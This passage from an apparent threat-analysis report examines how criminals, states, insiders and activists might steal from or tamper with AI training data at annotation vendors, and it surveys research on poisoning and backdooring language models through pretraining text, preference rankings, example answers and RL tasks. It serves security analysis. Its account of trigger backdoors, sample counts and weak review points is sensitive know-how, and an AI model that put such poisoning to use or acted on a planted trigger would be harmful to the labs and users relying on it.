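Well-paid employees betray their employers too. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter when he accepted a luxury watch and $200,000 from a Saudi official, and in 2022 an American jury convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, began without a bribe. According to Mint, prosecutors said he had been copying files for several months before a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer.

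These cases weaken the argument from pay but don't refute it. Better wages would make a vendor's staff more expensive to bribe, which should deter criminals who pay $200 at a time, but would do little against a state or a rich competitor trying to recruit one project manager. A vendor that raised pay for its task workers but let every manager open every customer's folder would have misspent the money.

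### Cheating for piecework pay

Most dishonest annotators want more pay for less effort and have no outside employer. Renting an account is usually fraud of this kind. It can even give the worker a reason to be careful, because a platform that notices bad work may suspend the account, cutting off the worker's income. One of the Kenyan applicants told AlgorithmWatch that avoiding trouble was "all about quality of the work submitted". Some account sharing is not criminal in any ordinary sense, such as when relatives take turns on one account or friends lend accounts to migrants who are not allowed to work.

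Cheating can also harm someone other than the lab. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that it trains clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. If a banker uploads a former employer's spreadsheet to finish a task faster, he betrays the bank, and the lab gets useful data it may have no right to use.

### Where suspicion falls

The cases do not support a decision to stop hiring in places like Kenya and Indore, even though account traders and call-centre workers there are easy to suspect. The ByteDance intern and the Beijing engineer worked in the offices of technology companies, and Ding worked for Google in California. The Kenyan workers reporters met were trying to get a foreigner's wage for the same task, and one said half the pay went to the Canadian who owned the account.

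TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, as Weiss reports. The plaintiffs say the company could not tell who was involved. If TaskUs is right that only two employees stole data, at least 224 of those dismissed had stolen nothing. Mass dismissals like this also leave many people with a grievance and a good knowledge of the company's systems.

Broad screening has the same problem. Suppose three of a vendor's 30,000 workers are taking bribes, and a screening method catches all three but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 303 people, about 300 of them innocent. If the method relies on nationality or location, most of those 300 will come from the same few countries. Limiting what workers in each role can access protects a lab better without accusing anyone.

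### Has an annotator tampered with data for an outsider?

No annotator is publicly known to have tampered with training data on an outsider's behalf. The Coinbase bribes bought copies of records. The Beijing engineer destroyed training data partly for an outsider's benefit, but he was a staff engineer, and the outsider wanted storage space rather than a damaged model.

A case could have gone undetected, because a vendor that finds strange answers usually closes the account and has little reason to ask whether someone was paying the worker.

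Bribery also suits theft better than tampering, because a worker can prove the theft by sending the briber a photograph of a customer's account. A worker paid to submit a poisoned answer can send a screenshot of it and then submit an honest one. Even if the worker submits the poisoned answer, the briber cannot tell whether a reviewer rejected it or whether the lab trained on it. An outsider who wanted to tamper with a lab's data would do better to recruit an engineer, who could at least show that the change was in the file the vendor delivered.

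## Ideological groups: protest, sabotage and political influence

An ideological actor is a person or group that acts to advance a cause, rather than for money or national advantage. Activists need no bribe and may not mind losing their jobs, so some of what deters criminals and rival labs would not deter them. An annotator who spoils work over a pay dispute is an aggrieved insider rather than an ideological actor, although one person can have both motives.

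### Three aims

Some ideological actors want to hinder AI development, usually because they think AI threatens humanity or people's livelihoods. They would count any damage or delay to a model as a success. At an annotation vendor, they might sabotage graders or try to stop deliveries.

Others protest against the use of people's work or labour. An artist who wants her paintings kept out of training data does not need the model to fail, and might accept a licence fee. An annotator with a similar complaint might publish a lab's instructions to show what it asks of its workers.

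A political influencer here means someone who wants a model to give different political or moral answers. This person needs the model to work well and stay popular, and would be most interested in preference rankings and rubrics on contested subjects. They may believe they are improving the model, but their plan still depends on the lab receiving judgments it did not ask for.

### Poison Fountain

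The Poison Fountain campaign drew press attention in January 2026. According to Futurism, the campaign calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species on its website and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Website owners who join the campaign set their servers to recognise AI companies' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for training, and to send them material from Poison Fountain instead of the requested pages. The material looks like ordinary code or technical writing but contains mistakes that, for example, make a program do the opposite of what it should.

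The best evidence on Poison Fountain's effect comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), in which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its samples and checked 322 by hand. About 68 per cent of those checked had at least one defect, and the rest had nothing obviously wrong with them. A public set of filters for training data passed 93.6 per cent of the code, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Some filters rejected much more of the text, and one rejected almost all of it.

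Very little of this material seems to have reached the sources labs use for data. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in the first six 2026 editions of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, and all 14 came from the Poison Fountain developer's own site. Labs also run private crawlers, which could have collected more. The researchers did not train a model on the material, and nobody has publicly shown that it made any lab's model worse. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners planted a simple backdoor with roughly 250 documents, but those all taught the same behaviour, whereas Poison Fountain's mistakes are scattered over many subjects.

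The campaign also looks smaller than its publicity suggests. Its developer wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit group. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts about actions against AI across 25 Reddit communities, and fewer than 5 per cent of them concerned this kind of data poisoning.

Poison Fountain targets data that labs collect without asking, rather than data they order from annotation vendors. Another tool, Slopinator, packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub, where a vendor looking for material for coding tasks might pick them up. A vendor that buys companies' private code would mostly avoid this risk.

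A source told The Register that the people behind Poison Fountain work for major American AI companies, according to Futurism's summary of the report. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, it matters because a lab's own engineer could do far more damage than a website owner, and wouldn't need a crawler to pick up the poisoned data.

### Nightshade

Nightshade is a tool for artists who object to AI companies training on their pictures. It alters images in ways that people barely notice but that teach a model the wrong association. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs, for example, might start drawing cats when asked for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered images can spoil a model's response to one chosen word, according to research that Zhang and colleagues review.

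*Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, suggests that such attacks could encourage AI companies to negotiate licences for the pictures they use. The artist therefore doesn't need to ruin a model if the company will pay for her work or leave it alone.

Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, have together passed 8.8 million downloads, according to the researchers who developed LightShed, a method for undoing both. Downloads indicate how many people are angry or worried, but they don't measure how many altered pictures a lab has trained on. No lab has publicly reported that Nightshade damaged a commercial model.

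Nightshade is also far removed from a vendor's situation. An artist who alters her own picture before posting it has no agreement with the company that copies it, whereas an annotator who altered paid work would be breaking an agreement to do it honestly, however good the cause. The two situations would be more alike if a vendor licensed a collection of pictures without noticing that some artists had treated theirs with Nightshade.

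### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI reversed it, began publishing Grok's prompts and promised stricter review of changes.

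The effect was obvious and short-lived. xAI did not name the person responsible or give a motive, so calling the change ideological is an inference from its content.

This incident shows that one person with the right access can change a widely used model's political answers within hours. It was not an attack on a vendor, because it happened inside a lab and altered no training data. Someone who manipulated a vendor's preference rankings would need much longer and could not be sure of the result. However, a slant from training would be harder to remove, because the lab could not simply restore the earlier instructions.

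Propagandists have also tried to influence models through the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that English-language articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew models' answers on Russian foreign policy, though the article count can't show that it has. The network serves a state's interests, so its operators fit better with the states discussed earlier, but an activist group could copy the method. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies public comment sections as a way to place text on many websites without owning any of them.

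### The node-ipc sabotage

node-ipc is a free JavaScript package that helps programs exchange messages, and many other developers' software depended on it. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, released versions that guessed each computer's location from its internet address. If the computer seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote its files with a heart symbol. He had disguised the code so that a casual reader would not recognise it.

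He withdrew the destructive code within about a day. Later versions included a different package that left an anti-war message on users' desktops. He openly described that package as a protest.

Nobody has reliably counted the damage. Someone claiming to represent an American human rights organisation wrote that the code had wiped more than 30,000 messages and files from the organisation's server in Belarus, including evidence of Russian war crimes. Nobody has confirmed this, but the code checked only where a computer was, so it would have treated such an organisation the same as a Russian ministry.

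Of these cases, node-ipc comes closest to what an ideological insider could do at an annotation vendor. Miller did not need to break in because users trusted him to change the software, much as a vendor's engineer has permission to change a grader or a finished file. The RL environments that vendors build can also include free packages like his, so a stranger's protest code could run on a lab's machines without anyone at the vendor having agreed to it.

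### Protest needs publicity, and tampering needs secrecy

Activists who want to tamper with training data and also publicize their protest face a trade-off. A protest needs publicity to change minds, but tampering usually works only while the lab does not know about it, because a lab that knows will discard the bad data or retrain.

Nightshade shows how making a tool public can help others defeat it. Anyone can download such tools, so researchers used them to produce altered pictures, learned what the alterations had in common, and built *LightShed*, a program that finds and removes them. Poison Fountain has a similar weakness. It generates new material for every request, so a lab cannot filter it by matching known text, but its supporters announce web addresses on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use those announcements to decide what to exclude.

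Publicity would make a backdoor less effective, but it does less harm to Nightshade. Artists can say publicly that they use the tool without revealing which pictures they have treated, and a company that has to check every picture may find it cheaper to license them. A person who plants a backdoor in a vendor's data cannot even name the vendor without giving the lab a good idea of where to look.

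An activist group that had tampered with the data could stay quiet until the lab releases the model and then reveal what it did. This would embarrass the lab badly, but everyone involved would have to keep silent for months, and there might be nothing to reveal if the lab had rejected the data. A false claim of tampering would be easier, as it would be for an extortionist, and the group could cause a delay with a press release.

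In an essay for Stuff (2026), three academics at Monash University argue that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They compare it with sabotage in past labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls, and cite the philosopher John Rawls. But Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act, which fits an open campaign much better than a false answer submitted in secret. The academics also warn that poisoning may hurt the users it is supposed to protect, because people trust AI systems too readily.

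For a protester at a vendor, leaking makes more sense than tampering. A worker who gives a journalist the lab's instructions gets immediate publicity, with the documents as proof. This would be theft, but it could be justified if the instructions revealed serious wrongdoing. A lab worried about activists should therefore probably expect them to leak its instructions before they try to poison its data.

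### Signing up is easier than having an effect

An activist can take a paid job at a vendor instead of breaking in, because vendors are always looking for workers. Unlike a North Korean operator, the activist can apply under a real name, with real qualifications, and pass an identity check honestly. The check cannot reveal what the applicant intends to do, though most people with strong views about AI would do the job properly.

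Having any effect after that is much harder. Suppose 500 workers each rank 20 pairs of answers, and 2 per cent of the 10,000 pairs concern a disputed political question. Five activists among the workers would together see about two of the 200 political pairs. If they had never spoken to each other, they might not even favour the same side.

If 50 activists joined the same project and agreed what to do, they would rank about 20 of the 200 political pairs. On a question that divides the other workers equally, they would raise support for their preferred answer from 50 to 55 per cent. If nine in ten of the others opposed that answer, support would rise from 10 to 19 per cent, and it would still lose. A small coordinated group therefore has the best chance of changing the result where honest workers are evenly divided.

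Getting 50 people onto one project would be hard, because the vendor decides who works on which project. The organisers would also have to avoid recruiting a journalist, an informer or somebody who talks too much. As with bribery, one sympathetic engineer would be more useful to them than all 50 annotators.

Large groups can coordinate if they don't mind being seen. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story for a time. The group had influenced what a system found when it searched the web rather than what a model learned in training. Reddit regards the group as satire. The same method would work badly against a paid project with named workers, because the vendor could also read the group's plans.

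### Annotators who happen to agree

Suppose a lab asks 300 annotators which of two answers about immigration is fairer, and 240 of them support the same political party. Each gives an honest opinion, but the model still ends up favouring that party's view. Annotators' ratings do vary with their politics. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

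The vendor is not compromised here. The lab asked for these people's judgment and received it, and nobody else controlled their answers. The lab has chosen a poor sample or asked too vague a question. It could recruit a wider range of people, or replace "fairer" with a rubric that defines fairness.

Annotators would compromise the vendor if some of them secretly agreed to give answers other than their honest judgments in order to change the model, because they would be using their access for something the lab had not authorised. They could do this without an outside organiser. Merely talking to each other would not be a compromise, even if some of them changed their minds, although it may break a rule that they should work independently.

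In a harder case, an advocacy group quietly urges its members to join the project and answer honestly. No single answer is false, but the lab mistakes a pool filled with the group's members for a normal cross-section of workers. This should count as tampering if the group hides its role and gets enough members onto the project to affect the result, because an outsider is deliberately shaping what the vendor delivers. It should not count if members join independently after reading an article about political bias in AI.

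A useful test is whether the participants would willingly tell the lab how they joined the project and how they chose their answers. The lab can also send the same questions to new workers who have similar politics but no connection with the project. If their answers match the original workers' answers, a shared opinion is the likely explanation. If they don't match, the lab has a reason to look for coordination, though the original workers may have read the instructions differently.

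### A lab that chooses which views to reward

Labs tell annotators how to handle politics. In 2023 OpenAI published part of its guidelines and said that reviewers should not favour any political group. In 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, in its training documents, told its own annotators, called tutors, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture".

Suppose a lab tells a vendor to reward answers that support a particular political party. The vendor's workers comply, and the model becomes partisan. The model's users may have good reason to object, especially if the lab advertises it as neutral. But the vendor is not compromised, because its customer is the lab, which received what it ordered.

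The answer changes if the lab did not authorize the instruction. A project manager at the vendor who adds a political line to the lab's guidelines has tampered with the data, even if every annotator follows the guidelines. If a lab employee adds the line without permission, as someone reportedly did with Grok's prompt, the fault lies inside the lab, and the vendor has no obvious way to know. The vendor could ask the lab to have a second person approve any change to political instructions.

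## Would an attacker choose the vendor over another route?

An annotation vendor can be easy to break into and still be a poor target. An attacker who wants a lab's methods might do better to recruit one of its researchers, and one who wants to damage its model could publish bad material on the web and wait for the lab to collect it. The risk to a vendor depends partly on what else an attacker could do with the same time and money.

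### The other routes

Breaking into the lab itself would give an attacker the most. A lab holds its orders to every vendor, the model weights, the training code and the results of its experiments. An intruder could also alter data after the last quality check. But labs work hard to keep intruders out, and a break-in at one lab exposes only that lab's secrets.

A vendor's files cover less, but they concern an important stage of training. ChinaTalk attributes the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a huge mass of text. Post-training uses the example answers, rankings and environments that vendors sell. If ChinaTalk is right, a thief could learn part of what made the newer model better by stealing a vendor's files.

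A recruited lab researcher can explain things that aren't written down, and a rival lab can simply hire one. A vendor's project manager would probably cost a state less to recruit and may see orders from several labs, but often knows only what a lab asked for, not why.

Distillation requires only accounts with the stronger model's developer. It captures what a released model can already do, but not the developer's plans, its graders or anything about its unreleased models. Kannegieter takes Anthropic's and OpenAI's complaints about distillation as a sign that Chinese labs will also seek stolen vendor data. The opposite inference is about as reasonable, since a lab that can copy good answers from the finished model has less use for the data that went into it. Labs can lawfully buy much of the rest, so theft would mainly add exclusive work and confidential instructions.

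Neither distillation nor purchase lets anyone change a competitor's model. The easiest way to do that without a vendor is to publish on the open web, where nobody checks an attacker's identity or reviews the work. But most of what the attacker publishes never reaches a lab's training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* looked for comment sections on about 180,000 web pages and found them on 3.4 per cent. It then simulated what would happen to planted comments as a lab extracted and filtered the text, without posting anything on a real site. It estimated a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a given page would end up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages.

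A vendor's deliveries are much more likely to reach the model, because the lab has paid for them and intends to use them, but the attacker has to get past hiring and review.

### The best route for each actor

| Actor | Likely aim | Best route | Required skill | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Money | Any company that a stolen password opens, sometimes a vendor | Moderate | Strong for theft (the Mercor breach); none for tampering |
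| Rival lab | A competitor's methods | Hiring, buying and distillation | Moderate, with a large budget | Good for hiring and buying; disputed for distillation; none for tampering |
| State that wants to copy or track foreign labs | Methods and plans | Lab staff, with vendors as an easier second source | Moderate to high | A lab employee's theft with no proven state role; no confirmed case at a vendor |
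| State that wants sabotage | A delayed or corrupted model | The lab's own systems, or an engineer at a vendor | Very high | None involving training data |
| Insider | Money or revenge | The access they already have | Low for theft, higher for tampering | Good for bribery at a support contractor and disruption inside a lab; none for tampering at a vendor |
| Ideological group | Publicity, delay or a political slant | Web pages from outside, leaks from inside | Low to try, high to have an effect | Good for attempts; none for damage to a commercial model |

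The "best route" column is based on the assumption that the attacker can choose a route. That is reasonable for a state or a large lab, but not for an insider, who uses the access the job provides, or for a criminal who has bought a batch of stolen passwords and tries them all. A vendor can therefore suffer a theft even if an attacker who compared routes would have chosen a different one.

A state can also use several routes at once. It might recruit a researcher for the explanations and break into a vendor for the files. Material from the vendor could also help it get into the lab.

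### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula helps to show what the choice depends on:

Net value = (chance of success × gain) − cost − (chance of exposure × penalty)

Suppose a criminal who wants money and a state that wants to sabotage a foreign model each consider attacking a vendor or a lab. The numbers below are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The state's gain is what it would pay to delay the model by several months. The criminal's penalty is what he would pay to stay out of prison, and the state's penalty is the cost of sanctions and retaliation.

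| Actor and route | Chance of success | Gain | Cost | Chance of exposure | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, vendor | 30% | 2 | 0.05 | 10% | 3 | 0.25 |
| Criminal, lab | 2% | 20 | 0.3 | 15% | 3 | −0.35 |
| State, vendor | 5% | 2,000 | 10 | 20% | 500 | −10 |
| State, lab | 10% | 2,000 | 50 | 25% | 500 | 25 |

The criminal has a 30 per cent chance of gaining $2 million by attacking the vendor, which is worth $600,000 on average. Subtracting the $50,000 cost of the attack and $300,000 for the 10 per cent chance of a $3 million penalty leaves an expected gain of $250,000. The lab offers him ten times the gain, but he would expect to lose $350,000 by attacking it. The state would choose the lab because it expects to lose $10 million by attacking the vendor.

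Now change one number, the state's chance of success at the vendor, from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The net value of that route rises from a loss of $10 million to a gain of $90 million, and the state prefers the vendor. Anything above 6.75 per cent would be enough. The criminal's choice is less sensitive, because his chance of success at the lab would have to rise from 2 per cent to more than 5 per cent before he preferred it. (He would also compare both with a hospital or a bank, which the table leaves out.)

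The state's chance of success is hard to estimate because it depends on several steps. The state has to get access to the vendor, get altered data past the vendor's reviewers, get it past the lab's own checks, and have the data change the finished model as intended. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the plan would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, and the state would still choose the lab. If one step had a 60 per cent chance instead, the total would be 7.5 per cent, and the state would choose the vendor.

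### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers have studied the final step, in which altered data changes the model, much more than the earlier ones. They usually put poisoned data straight into the training set of a fairly small model, so their results apply to an attacker who has already got the data past anyone who might have stopped it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents were meant to teach a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The backdoor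 worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

In this study, the same number of poisoned documents was enough for the largest models as for the smallest, even though the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

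Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which uses data closer to what vendors supply. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is simple, and few attackers would gain much from it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training a lab does before releasing a model, and in one experiment more training on clean text weakened the backdoor. They mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but call the feasibility of this "less well studied".

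A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean examples, preference data and reinforcement learning. The backdoor, which made an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, survived all three. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the command on about 93 per cent of the test prompts with one kind of trigger and about 10 per cent with another.

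Those percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The attack also used far more than 250 documents. The researchers estimate that 0.1 per cent of the text is roughly half a million documents. When they used only 2,500, with the less effective trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. So a backdoor that is useful to an attacker and survives a lab's later training may require many more than 250 documents.

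We also don't know what happens in frontier models, which are far larger. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became stronger as models grew. The study of web comments found the opposite for a milder effect, a planted preference for one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. Both results may be right, because the two studies planted different things in different ways.

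### Poisoned rankings, answers and tasks

Hu and colleagues treat post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe" and note that attacks on it require access that ordinary web users lack. Someone who has compromised a vendor has that access, so experiments on later stages of training are a better guide to attacks on vendor data.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the classic experiment on preference rankings, simulated a dishonest annotator who marks harmful answers as better whenever a secret word is present. It used an existing set of rankings and models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Altering 0.5 per cent of the rankings was enough to corrupt the model that learns to score answers. When the secret word was present, that model's accuracy at recognising the harmless answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent.

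The chatbot trained on those scores was much harder to corrupt. It stayed safe until the researchers had altered about 5 per cent of the rankings, and they thought altering that many might be impractical. In the earlier hypothetical order of 10,000 answers from 500 workers, 5 per cent is the entire output of 25 people. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checked the rankings and that the lab reused the same prompts in both stages of training, so a careful lab might be safer. But an attack limited to a single harmful subject needed only 3 per cent.

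Newer work mostly agrees that rankings are hard for an attacker to use effectively. In a test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs. The two models learned the attacker's preference almost perfectly, but their written answers only partly reflected it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the effect of rankings on a model as "less direct and harder to predict" than that of ordinary numerical rewards. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false rankings may need many of them.

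An attacker who can also change the example answers has a better chance. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on poisoned example answers, poisoned rankings or both. When they poisoned only the example answers, later training on clean rankings reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero. With a training method that uses a separate scoring model, poisoning only the rankings also did very little, but poisoning both worked in the larger models. With a method that trains the model directly on the rankings, poisoning 2 per cent of the rankings was enough on its own in a small model.

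A lab is therefore safer if it buys the two products from separate vendors and tests the model at the end of training as well as after each stage. But Sanderson and colleagues used small models and a short training process, and real labs may put several more stages between the two products.

Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader uses no rankings that an attacker could poison, but an attacker can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks, about 2 per cent of the training set on average, without changing the grader. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, the models gave harmful answers to between 64 and 76 per cent of harmful requests that included the backdoor trigger, up from between 9 and 25 per cent before. Without the trigger, they behaved much like models trained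 on clean tasks.

Guo and colleagues also compared three kinds of vendor data. Attacks through example answers needed the fewest poisoned samples, about 50, but made the models worse at other work, which could alert a lab. Human feedback was the hardest to use for an attack. Poisoned reinforcement learning tasks fell in between and did little visible damage, though the trigger was a long set of instructions that a defender could look for. The experiment covered only backdoors that make a model break its safety rules.

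*Malice in Agentland* by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) is the study that most resembles an attack through a vendor. In one of its scenarios, the attacker poses as a data provider and sells records of an agent doing tasks to a developer, having poisoned a few of the records. Agents trained on such records leaked users' confidential information in more than 80 per cent of tests that included the attacker's trigger, and still did their ordinary tasks well. Four programs meant to catch bad behaviour and one method that inspects a model's weights failed to stop the attack. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not have to persuade a real customer to accept the data.

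Producing enough bad items is probably not the main obstacle for an attacker at a vendor, since 200 would be only 2% of an order of 10,000. The experiments provide little evidence on whether those items would get past a vendor's reviewers and a lab's tests, or would still work after the lab had mixed them with other vendors' data and trained a frontier model on the result. In the worked example, these results support raising the odds of the final step for example answers and reinforcement-learning tasks, and keeping them low for rankings. They are almost no help in estimating the odds of the three earlier steps.

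### The argument from the lack of a known case

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used an annotation vendor to tamper with a frontier model, so a sceptic can reasonably call the threat speculative. Vendors have supplied labs for years and have given huge numbers of people some access. If tampering were both easy and useful, somebody should have caught at least one clumsy attacker by now. Hidden attacks on software have been discovered, including the SolarWinds and XZ Utils backdoors. The poisoning experiments don't answer this objection, because researchers who poison their own models show that tampering is possible without showing that anyone else wants to do it.

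The usual reply is that an extortionist announces a theft to get paid, as Lapsus$ did with Mercor, while tampering works only while nobody notices it. For example, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and they never issued the attacker's command on one standard set of prompts that lacked the trigger.

The strength of this reply depends on how often tampering would become public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 10 per cent chance that an attacker has tampered with a lab's data through a vendor. If such a case would become public nine times in ten, the lack of one should reduce that estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would become public only three times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 7 per cent, which gives the sceptic little support.

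The reply is seriously limited because it could justify any fear, even the claim that every frontier model already has a backdoor, since a good backdoor would stay hidden. Kannegieter suggests that more sophisticated hackers may also have been after Mercor's data, but admits this is speculation. A lack of evidence can be compatible with a hidden attack, but it isn't a reason to believe in one, so worry about tampering has to rest on motive, access and the experiments.

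The reply also works only for skilled tampering. If crude sabotage were common, some lab or vendor would probably have publicly accused someone by now.

The strongest evidence for the threat would be a lab finding a working trigger in its own model and tracing the training examples behind it to an account at a vendor; a batch of strange answers would not be enough. Court records of someone paying an engineer to change particular data would also count, even if the attempt failed, because they would establish intent, which experiments cannot do.

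A sceptic's case would be helped most if a lab searched its models and old vendor deliveries for backdoors, found none, and published the result. That result would mean little unless the same methods had already found backdoors that other people had planted as a test, because the safeguards Boisvert and colleagues tried did not stop their own backdoors.

A lab could also pay testers to take jobs at its vendors, submit harmless marked errors and count how many reached the training set. If almost none did, the state in the worked example would be much less likely to succeed at the vendor and should try the lab or give up. If most did, the sceptic could still argue that nobody wants to attack this way, but could no longer argue that the vendors' checks would stop an attacker.
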